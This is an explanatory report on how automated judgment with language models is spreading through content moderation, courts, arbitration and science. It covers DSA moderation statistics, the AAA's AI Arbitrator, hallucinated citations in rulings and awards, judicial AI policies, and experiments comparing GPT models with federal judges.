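# Automated Judgment in Law, Public Policy and Science: Its Spread, Risks and Governance

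## What is an automated judgment pipeline, and how did content moderation shape it?

An automated judgment pipeline is a chain of steps in which software applies a standard to a case and produces a label, a score, a ranking or a draft decision. The case may be a social media post, a court filing, a grant application or a scientific manuscript, and the standard may be a statute, a company's rules or a funder's criteria. Social media companies built very large pipelines for content moderation, which means deciding which posts and accounts break a platform's rules or the law. Courts, government agencies, journals and research funders have since begun to use similar pipelines for judgments that experts used to make. They use large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text that can read a document and write an assessment of it.

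Content moderation is the place to start because it has run at scale for years and European law now requires platforms to publish figures about it.

### The steps

Suppose a user reports a post as hate speech. At *intake*, the platform gathers the post and whatever context it chooses to pass along, such as the image, the thread and the account's history. Later steps cannot use anything that intake leaves out. The *written standard* is the platform's hate speech policy. People who build these systems often call such written criteria a rubric, whether a human or a model applies them. The *model* compares the post with the standard and returns a *score or label*, such as 0.87 or "violates".

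A *threshold* turns the score into an action. The platform might remove every post above 0.95, leave up every post below 0.60 and *route* the posts in between *to a person*. Whoever sets these numbers is deciding how many wrongful removals the platform will accept to catch one more threat. If the post comes down, its author should get a *notice* and a chance to *appeal*, and the platform should keep a *log* of what it did and why.

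The steps up to the threshold produce a judgment, and the notice, appeal and log let other people contest it. The technology does not require these last three, so an institution can copy the rest of the pipeline without them.

### Four roles for the model

How much of the judging the model does depends on where the person stands in the chain.

| Role | What the model hands over | What the person does |
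|---|---|---|
| Assisting | A summary, translation or search result | Judges the case and writes the decision |
| Triaging | A sorting of cases by urgency or promise | Judges the cases that the sorting brings forward |
| Recommending | A proposed outcome, often with reasons | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal |
| Deciding | An outcome that takes effect | Steps in after a complaint or during a spot check |

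A model can have several roles in one pipeline. In the example above, it decides at both ends of the scale and triages in the middle. If the moderator sees the score of 0.87 before looking at the post, the model also recommends. The roles can also overlap, because a model that sorts an application to the bottom of a pile nobody finishes has in effect decided it, whatever the institution calls the arrangement.

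### From word lists to written policies

The earliest automated moderation used string matching to block any text that contained a word from a human-written list. Such filters are cheap and easy to inspect, but they don't account for context. In 1996, AOL's filter blocked residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from registering because the town's name contains an obscene word.

Trained classifiers came next. People label many thousands of posts as violating or acceptable, and a training procedure adjusts a statistical model until its scores match the labels. A classifier can detect patterns that no word list contains. But it learns the policy only through the labellers' choices, so a change in the rules requires new labels and new training. A classifier trained on hate speech also can't be used to judge nudity or grant applications.

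With an LLM, the platform can put the policy into the prompt next to the post and ask whether the post violates it. It can change the rule by editing the text. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) reports that platforms now routinely use LLMs this way to apply terms such as "hate speech" and "incitement". The drawback, which the paper calls ambiguity collapse, is that the model picks a single meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones.

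This last step let the method spread beyond social media. A classifier needs a large labelled dataset for each task, which a platform can afford but a town council or a small foundation usually cannot. An LLM needs only written criteria, which most institutions that judge things already have. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an early case. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". Instead of having staff review each book, it had ChatGPT screen the whole catalogue, which didn't require training a classifier.

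Meanwhile, AI developers had arrived at the same method because they needed to grade their own systems' free-text answers. Human raters were slow and expensive. The standard automatic metrics, BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, mostly count how many words an answer shares with a reference text, which is a poor guide to the quality of a story or a set of instructions. So developers used one language model to grade another's answers. The name for this practice, LLM-as-a-judge, spread in 2023 after Lianmin Zheng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade chatbots' answers to open-ended questions.

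Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the method as a short formula:

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

Here x is the thing to evaluate, C is the context (usually a prompt with the criteria), ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model and E is the resulting evaluation. E can be a score (for instance from 1 to 10), a yes or no, a choice between two candidates, or a pick from a longer list. The survey reports that models agree with people more closely when comparing two candidates than when scoring each one. This matters for institutions because many of them ask for scores.

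The formula does not restrict x, so the same few lines of software can produce a peer review if a manuscript replaces the chatbot's answer and a journal's criteria replace the grading prompt. The formula also does not guarantee that E is correct, and Gu and colleagues add a second definition that includes validation and calibration, partly because model judges have biases. How much errors matter also depends on what the evaluation is for. A developer comparing two chatbots over thousands of answers can tolerate a fair number of misgraded ones, provided that the errors do not favour one side, but an applicant has only one application, so a single error can change the outcome.

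### Why a system that is right 95% of the time can be mostly wrong

If 1% of 1,000,000 posts break the rules, a system that is right 95% of the time on both violating and acceptable posts will flag 9,500 of the 10,000 violating posts and 49,500 of the 990,000 acceptable ones. Only about 16% of those 59,000 flags are correct, so if the platform removes every flagged post, about five out of six removals are mistakes.

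The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of cases that really do break the rules. If that share is b, and the system catches a share s of the violations and wrongly flags a share f of everything else, then

share of flags that are correct = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When b is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. A base rate of 1% is a realistic order of magnitude for a platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put removals at less than 1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram, though removals are only a rough proxy for violations. If b were 20%, about 83% of the same system's flags would be correct. For 95% of flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%, the system could wrongly flag only about one acceptable post in 2,000, instead of one in 20.

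Platforms get closer to that by setting a high threshold, but they then miss more violations. The usual measures are precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of violations that the system catches. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight large platforms gave for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%. In the example, a system with those rates would wrongly flag only about 200 posts but miss 4,800 violations.

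Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, after rounding. Accuracy is the share of all calls that are correct, so it is almost uninformative where violations are rare. In the example, a system that never flagged anything would score 99%. YouTube's reported figures are close to this, with an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15% for user content. A judging system's accuracy therefore needs to be read alongside the other two measures.

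### What the Digital Services Act added

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, covers the later steps of the pipeline in more detail than any other law. Its duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023 and to the others in February 2024.

Under Article 17, a service that restricts someone's post or account must send that person a statement of reasons. The statement sets out the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory; the facts behind it; whether the service used automated means; the legal or contractual ground and why the content falls under it; and how to seek redress. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what the record of a decision must preserve, calls the statement of reasons the most developed existing record of its kind.

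Online platforms also send a copy, without personal data, to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*. It shows 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, with 43% of the decisions classed as fully automated.

That 43% should be treated with caution because the database probably understates automation on social media. Trujillo and colleagues analysed 630 million statements from the eight platforms and found that TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated while Facebook and Instagram marked none, even though Meta's transparency reports describe extensive automation. X labelled nearly all of its decisions as manual, yet made them almost as soon as the content appeared. Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn also disclosed far more automation in their reports than in the database. The researchers could compare the two sources because platforms have had to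 publish the reports in a common format since July 2025.

TikTok is the clearest example of a model making the decisions. It removed roughly 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, and its automated systems took down 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). Its EU moderation staff had shrunk by about 41% since October 2024.

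A user who disagrees with a moderation decision can complain to the platform for free, and the platform must review the decision. By February 2026, users had appealed 165 million decisions this way and platforms had reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of the largest platforms' reports, finds a higher rate for the second half of 2025 alone, when those platforms reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, wholly or in part. The rate varied widely, from 9.6% at YouTube to 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN.

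These figures are not error rates, because people with a good case are more likely to complain, and many people with a good case never do. But they can help check a platform's claims. TikTok put the precision of its automated moderation at 97.6%, which implies that 2.4% of removals were wrong. Over the same six months, it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, or about 2.8% of the 259 million actions it reported taking on its own initiative. The two counts may not cover exactly the same decisions, but if they roughly do, appeals alone revealed more mistakes than the precision figure implies in total.

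Under Article 21, users can also take a dispute outside the platform. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) describes eleven certified dispute settlement bodies that take cases free of charge to the user and bill the platform. Their decisions do not bind the platform. Few people use this route. Platforms reported a total of 14,989 disputes in half a year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided.

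Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of these bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. In the nearly 3,000 cases where its staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. In 72% of all its decisions, the platform never sent the content, and the centre found for the user by default. Nobody outside the platform looked at the post in these default cases, and the platform can still ignore the result. Defaults probably also explain why the tally shows platforms losing 85.5% of out-of-court decisions, since including them raises Appeals Centre Europe's own figure from 59% to 88%.

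There is some dispute about whether the free route is a good design. Sullivan and colleagues, who run a working group of platforms on the subject, point out that in the laboratory experiment behind Article 21, complainants paid a fee that was refunded if they won, and rulings bound the platform. Without these features, they argue, the system rewards quantity over quality. The platforms pay for the disputes, so they have an interest in making this complaint, but the law does differ from the experiment. The external *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which the European Commission published in November 2026, lists fees among five problem areas, along with the exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions. It concludes that the mechanism is working but still developing.

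Regulators have had to intervene even to make illegal content easier to report. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made binding a set of commitments from Meta, which has four months to make its tool for reporting illegal content reachable within two clicks. Reaching it previously took 11 to 20 clicks, according to the Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026).

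### When the output is a ruling, a grant or a scientific verdict

According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms. The company that runs the pipeline also writes the standard, and can change it if it dislikes the results. A judge cannot rewrite a statute in this way. The parties argue over what its words mean, and the judge's reasons are part of the ruling, which means they can be challenged on appeal and used by later courts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues stress that institutions usually settle contested meanings through recognisable procedures, with authors whom others can identify and challenge, but a label with a confidence score provides neither.

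Mistakes in law, public policy and science are also harder to undo than mistakes in content moderation. A platform can restore a post late but more or less intact, whereas a tenant who wins on appeal may already have lost the flat. Grants come out of a fixed budget, so an inflated score for one proposal displaces another, and the author of the displaced proposal has no way of knowing it happened. A second moderator can check a removal against the policy, but it may take years to learn whether a surprising scientific result deserved publication.

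The base rates differ too. Funders and journals reject a large share of what they receive, so a model that screens for weak submissions does not face the 1% base rate that produces so many false alarms on platforms. But a programme with 300 applicants has too few cases to measure its error rate with much confidence, and outsiders have no large public record of its decisions to audit, as they do for platforms.

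Who must provide the second half of the pipeline depends on the domain. *Record Sufficiency* observes that the DSA's statement of reasons was made for a single domain. Courts have their own appeal routes. A rejected grant applicant or author often gets a letter and some comments, with no outside body to appeal to.

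## How much judging have courts and arbitrators handed to models?

Judges who use AI mostly use it to find and read legal material, and few report letting it shape a decision. Private arbitration has gone further. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers disputes that the parties have agreed to settle outside court, offers a system that drafts the whole award, though a human arbitrator still issues it.

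### What judges say they do with AI

The most reliable figures come from the US federal courts. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 from 1,738 judges by email in late 2025. Of the 112 who answered, more than 60% had used at least one of the AI tools in the questionnaire for their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one daily or weekly.

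With 112 answers, the margin of error from chance is about 9 percentage points either way. The 390 judges who did not reply create more uncertainty, because the share of the whole sample using AI could be anywhere from about 13%, if none of them used it, to about 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer questions about it.

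Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that among judges who use AI tools, 30% most often use them for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Fewer than 5% use them to inform or make decisions, to transcribe, or to edit and draft documents. If these figures record only each judge's main use, as "most often" suggests, they miss judges who mostly do research with AI but sometimes draft with it. Judges also have an obvious reason not to report that a chatbot helped them decide a case.

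Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a third of the federal judges studied let their staff use AI. This matters because law clerks often write the first draft of an opinion.

State courts appeared slower to adopt AI in 2025. In a survey that spring by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts, 17% of 443 judges and court professionals said their court used generative AI, although 68% of courts were short of staff (LawNext, *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises*, 2025). The federal figure of 60% measures use by individuals rather than by courts, and a judge can use ChatGPT in a court that has never bought an AI tool. The Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company sells AI research tools to lawyers and courts, has also reported that most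 of the courts it surveyed did not allow AI for court business.

Interviews give a better idea of how early adopters use AI. The two organisations' joint AI policy group spoke to 13 state and federal judges in October and November 2025. The judges mostly used AI for tasks they considered lower-risk, though some had it summarise long filings or draft written work. Several compared the model to a judicial intern and said they gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew, according to Law360 Canada's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. This precaution is sensible, but it limits the model to questions on which judges need the least help.

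### Uses that judges have disclosed in their rulings

Surveys depend on what judges choose to report, whereas a disclosure in a ruling shows what the model did. In the South African case *Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, the bank wanted a Mercedes back from a borrower in arrears, who said it had not credited his manual payments. Judge Wentzel-Thompson asked ChatGPT to reconcile his payments with the bank's ledger, found that the bank had credited them, and ordered him to return the car. *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026) quotes the judge's disclosure: "I have interrogated this reconciliation and am satisfied that it is accurate."

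Although the task was bookkeeping, it went beyond mere assistance because the answer also settled the borrower's main factual argument. The judge's check was therefore very important.

In another South African ruling that Mawson quotes, Judge Ingrid Opperman distinguished AI that helps a judge from AI that serves as a "decision-maker or verifier of last instance". *Mavundla v MEC* (2025) illustrates why asking a model whether a citation is real is no substitute for looking it up. Judge Bezuidenhout could find only two of the nine cases that a party's lawyers had cited. When the judge asked ChatGPT about one of the missing cases, it replied that the case existed and was relevant.

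In separate opinions since 2024, the US federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom has consulted chatbots about the ordinary meaning of words, including whether "landscaping" covers installing an in-ground trampoline. Daniel Ho, who directs a Stanford laboratory on regulation, objects in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) to the assumption that ChatGPT or Claude is "a lookup engine for American English". Developers train and tune these models to produce a certain kind of answer, so their output is not a neutral sample of how people use a word.

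### China's smart courts and other announcements

China has made AI part of a national programme of "smart courts", which also covers online filing, automatic transcription and searches for similar past cases. In June 2024 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court launched an LLM system to help judges at each stage from filing to drafting judgments. The Supreme People's Court had already said in a December 2022 opinion that AI may not decide a case in a judge's place and that its output is for reference only.

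Chinese courts' own announcements show that the software exists and what it is for, but they are much weaker evidence of how often judges adopt its drafts or how much they edit them.

Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a pilot in March 2026 with Learned Hand, a start-up that makes an AI tool for judges. The company says its customers also include trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court, but a court can be a customer without its judges relying on the tool in many rulings.

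### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, called it the first tool from a major arbitral institution to generate awards. It began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, so no one has to hold a hearing or judge a live witness's credibility. Both parties must agree to use it; otherwise, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

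The process below follows the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, apart from the conflict check, which comes from Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*.

| Stage | What the software does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict check | Proposes a checklist for finding conflicts of interest | The parties |
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties, who confirm or correct the summaries |
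| Case summary | Sets out the case, the positions and the key issues, with a timeline | The parties, whose comments go to the arbitrator |
| Issue summaries | Summarises the issues that need a decision | The arbitrator, who can edit them |
| Analysis | Analyses those issues | The arbitrator, who gives feedback |
| Draft award | Writes a proposed award | The arbitrator, who revises, finalises and issues it |

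The parties check the inputs but never see the analysis or the draft award. Parties to an ordinary arbitration do not see drafts either, but the arbitrator, or someone working under the arbitrator, writes them. A party who loses under the new process cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the software's reasoning or changed nothing.

The association says the AI acts "mainly as an analytical and summarizing tool". This fits the early stages, but a system that writes a proposed award is recommending an outcome. Gorer worries that arbitrators could become reviewers of machine output instead of independent adjudicators. Whether this happens depends on how well human review works in practice.

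The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained its AI arbitrator on arbitrators' reasoning in its past construction cases, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). It has since opened the tool to documents-only commercial disputes, a much broader category. Unless the AAA has added other training material, the tool relies on construction cases, which are a less obvious guide to these disputes.

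The AAA claims cost savings of 35–45% and time savings of 20–25%. No outside body has measured either, and the association's figures have changed. LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) reported that before the launch, AAA president Bridget Mary McCormack projected savings of 30–50% in cost and 25–30% in time. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the association was saying cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, which would be a cut of 40–50%, about twice the time saving it now advertises.

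The AI Arbitrator had not produced an award as of March 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel found in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The firm says this is partly because both sides must consent. Once a dispute has begun, a party that gains from delay has little reason to agree to a faster process, so most cases will probably have to come from contracts that name the AI Arbitrator in advance.

On its page, the AAA now attributes the time and cost savings to "early results", which implies that at least some cases have finished. But it doesn't give the number of awards, and its ranges for the savings are the same as those Quinn Emanuel quoted in the article that reported no awards, so they may still be projections. Until the AAA publishes the number of awards and the cases it compared them with, the AI Arbitrator is better evidence of what an institution is willing to delegate than of how much it has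 delegated.

In March 2026 the association also released a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision based on that party's submissions alone. The American Arbitration Association (2026) says the simulator uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. A party could use it to find out which arguments lead to favourable decisions before agreeing to a real case, which it cannot do with a human arbitrator.

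### Invented authorities in rulings and awards

Language models sometimes cite cases that do not exist, an error usually called hallucination. Most of the resulting scandals have involved lawyers, but some of the false citations have appeared in rulings.

In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out made-up quotations and misdescribed precedents. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that named the wrong parties and misquoted state law. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley that became public in October 2025, the judges said that an intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's opinion and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, for Wingate's order. Both drafts went out before the usual checks. Neals then put his chambers' unwritten ban on generative AI into writing. Wingate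 began requiring a second clerk to review each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

A judge can also sign an order based on invented cases without anyone at the court using AI. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, as is common in many American courts. The appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500.

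The most detailed court ruling so far on handing judgment to a model concerns an arbitrator. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a group of care providers claimed C$1,225,000 from a Quebec health authority. The arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025 because it had missed a 90-day contractual deadline. Every legal authority in the award was fictitious: three court decisions, an earlier arbitral award and an article attributed to a real professor. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award on 22 April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to appoint a new arbitrator. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment because of AI-generated reasoning.

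The court annulled the award because it found that the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, had improperly delegated the power to decide, not because the award got the law wrong. An error of law is not a ground for annulment in Quebec. Jeanniot gave *Global Arbitration Review* a different account, saying that the reasoning was his own and that he had then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he did not check.

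If that account is right, a person made the decision and the model only added reasons afterwards. But nobody could tell this from the award. The court held that it did not need expert evidence to establish AI use and could infer the delegation on the balance of probabilities, partly because the award's only legal support was invented sources. An arbitrator who uses a model to write the reasons after deciding a case therefore risks a finding that the decision was also delegated to the model.

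The court said that an award may survive if AI use was "minimal or peripheral", and that courts must weigh the nature of the failing and its effects on the integrity of the process and on the award. It compared AI tools to law clerks and research assistants, who may help as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasoning. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) interprets this as guidance for judges as well.

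The same award might have survived in the United States, where federal law lets courts overturn an award only on narrow grounds such as misconduct, bias or arbitrators exceeding their powers. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that a hallucinated citation alone would probably not suffice. In the one American case to raise the question, a consumer accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute with the games company Valve. A federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without answering the question.

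Mayer Brown explains that in England, the losing party would have to show that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the invented authorities. That could be difficult when the result follows from a plain contractual deadline. French law is stricter about who decides and allows only natural persons to act as arbitrators. California may move in that direction. In January 2026, its Senate passed a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly.

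### The judiciaries' own rules

England and Wales has the most developed policy of those compared here. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. It governs how the senior judiciary, the courts service and the Ministry of Justice adopt AI tools, and complements separate guidance for individual judges. According to Scottish Legal News' report *England*, AI may not decide the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. A steering group must assess each new product or use before it goes ahead.

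The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off (Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). The judiciary has run pilots on summaries, transcription, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies and document analysis. The last two come closest to judging. A chronology that leaves out an event can change how a judge sees the evidence, and a judge who checks only the listed entries will not notice the omission.

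The separate guidance, last updated in October 2025, accepts AI for summaries and administrative work but warns against using it for legal research or analysis, according to Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*. But American federal judges use AI for legal research more than for anything else, perhaps partly because of the tools they choose. They were more likely to use specialist legal platforms than general chatbots, according to the ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*. Such platforms can search databases of real cases, though they are not a complete protection, since Jeanniot also used a legal AI tool.

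The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines prohibit judges from delegating decisions to any computer program, and the Quebec court extended this principle to arbitrators. South Africa had no finished policy when Judge Wentzel-Thompson used ChatGPT. Its judges resolved in July 2026 that a committee should complete a draft that clearly lists permitted and prohibited uses, and in October they were still waiting for it.

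In the United States, both state courts and the federal judiciary have issued rules or guidance on judges' own use of AI. New York's state courts adopted an interim policy in October 2025 that covers all judges and staff on any device they use for court work, including their own (Getman, 2025, *New York State Courts Announce Interim Policy for AI Use*). The federal judiciary's interim guidance, issued in July 2025, advises against delegating core judicial functions to AI and encourages individual courts to write their own policies.

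Formal federal rulemaking on AI has stalled. Officials are close to shelving it because of objections about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The judiciary published proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment in August 2025. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output, such as a program's estimate of how a crash happened, without an expert witness to explain it. The output would have to pass the same reliability tests as expert testimony. The rule covers evidence rather than how judges work, so it would not stop a federal judge from asking a chatbot to draft an opinion.

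## Do models decide cases the way judges do?

Two experiments gave language models the same case files as US federal judges, and most of the models followed the letter of the law more closely than the judges did. The experiments cannot show whether this makes the models better judges, because that depends on what judges are supposed to do.

### A war crimes appeal

The first experiment was initially run on 31 federal judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked them to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding and abetting war crimes by supporting the forces that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes.

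The judges had an hour with the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal ruling. The researchers varied the earlier ruling and the defendant. Some judges received a ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which favours upholding the conviction, while the others received a ruling that it was necessary. Neither precedent was binding, so judges could lawfully depart from it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The researchers treated this difference as legally irrelevant.

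The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage points. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, then gave the case to 91 students from elite US law schools, who followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

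Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment alone was about 164,000 words, more than the model could take in, so the model worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent, but received the facts, briefs and statute in full. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and counts in the paper.

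| | Precedent favours conviction | Precedent favours reversal | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| 91 students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, 100 runs | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |

The judges' gap between the two defendants is 37 points here rather than 45, probably because Spamann and Klöhn later corrected the data for three judges whose decisions contradicted their written reasons.

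As with the students, the precedent changed GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character made no statistically significant difference. But GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in 76% of runs when the precedent favoured overturning it. Posner and Saran suspect it is biased towards upholding, since most real appeals fail. Much of the difference between GPT-4o and the judges comes from one version of the case, where the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, and the judges did so 40% of the time. In the other three versions, the gap was 16 percentage points or less.

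The judges also upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal, a result that neither theory of judging predicts. There were about eight judges per version, so chance may explain this result and part of the sympathy effect, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 61 points.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran think this could explain the model's behaviour. Language models learn from opinions and textbooks, which contain what Posner and Saran call the "official story" that judges simply apply the law. These texts seldom record what else influenced the judge's decision.

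Prompting did little to change this. When the researchers told GPT-4o that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond formal rules, and it used policy arguments to defend the result the precedent already required. When they asked how 25 judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version.

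Posner and Saran also ran the experiment 14 more times with different models and settings. In 12 of these reruns, the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges', though the gap could still be large. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, differed from the students by an average of 33 points. That gap is consistent with the model following the precedent in nearly every run, which would make it more legalistic than the students. The two exceptions were both runs of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which at one setting tended to do the opposite of what the precedent advised. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was influenced by sympathy. A tendency to follow the law is therefore common among these models but not universal.

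### A car accident

American judges rarely hear war crimes appeals, so a second experiment used a routine case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed the damages for a car accident. The injured passenger had $750,000 in damages for pain, disfigurement and similar harm. Nebraska law allowed her to recover the full amount, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

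Some judges sat in Wyoming, which has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

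The judges reached the legally expected answer 52% of the time, which is close to chance. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran the materials through GPT-5, which gave the expected answer in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, GPT-4o 90%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50%. GPT-4.1 chose the law of the parties' home state every time, which was right under South Dakota's standard but wrong under Wyoming's rule.

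Sympathy for one party had no significant effect on the judges this time. Many seem to have disliked the cap itself, as only 31% applied Kansas law, although it was the expected answer for 46%. Posner and Saran argue that some of these departures from the expected answer may not be errors, because South Dakota's standard lists several factors that judges can reasonably weigh differently. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there.

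This defence doesn't work for Wyoming, because its rule leaves no such room. When the accident happened in Kansas and the passenger was the more sympathetic party, only a third of the judges applied the cap. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests some judges avoided the cap even where the law plainly required it.

### Better judges, or worse ones?

One reading is that the models are better judges. They applied the law as written, so people in the same legal position got the same result whether or not they were likeable. When judges depart from the law without admitting it, the losing party has nothing to challenge on appeal. Posner and Saran discuss a supporting example from a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. In that study, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a statistical model could cut jailing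 by 41.9% without increasing crime. The model did better partly because many judges also weighed the seriousness of the charge.

The other reading comes from legal realism. Legislatures can't foresee every case, so on this view a judge's job includes some departures from the letter of the law, to soften a rule that would produce an absurd or cruel result. The damages cap is an example. Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional. Thirteen other state supreme courts have struck down similar caps. The judges who avoided the cap departed from the law in their case file, but many of their colleagues shared their objection.

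Posner and Saran favour the second reading, mainly because GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as students did. If the model is the better judge, they argue, then so are law students. Posner put it to an audience in April 2026 as a question: "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports the lecture.)

This argument is weaker than it sounds. Students could be better than judges at following a precedent on paper and much worse at the rest of the job, such as running a trial or assessing a witness. The argument also assumes that experience explains why the judges departed from the law, and that the departures were wise. That is plausible for the cap but harder to believe for the war crimes appeal, where the decisions varied with a defendant's remorse and perhaps his nationality. Remorse could conceivably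 bear on what he intended, but no judge gave that as a reason.

The experiments show which facts change a decision, because the researchers altered one fact at a time and kept the rest of the file the same. Real rulings rarely allow such a comparison. But the experiments can't show which decisions were better, since that requires a standard other than the law and the judges' own choices, and the two sides disagree about what that standard should be. The experiments also cover only two cases, and the judges worked under time pressure without their usual clerks and colleagues.

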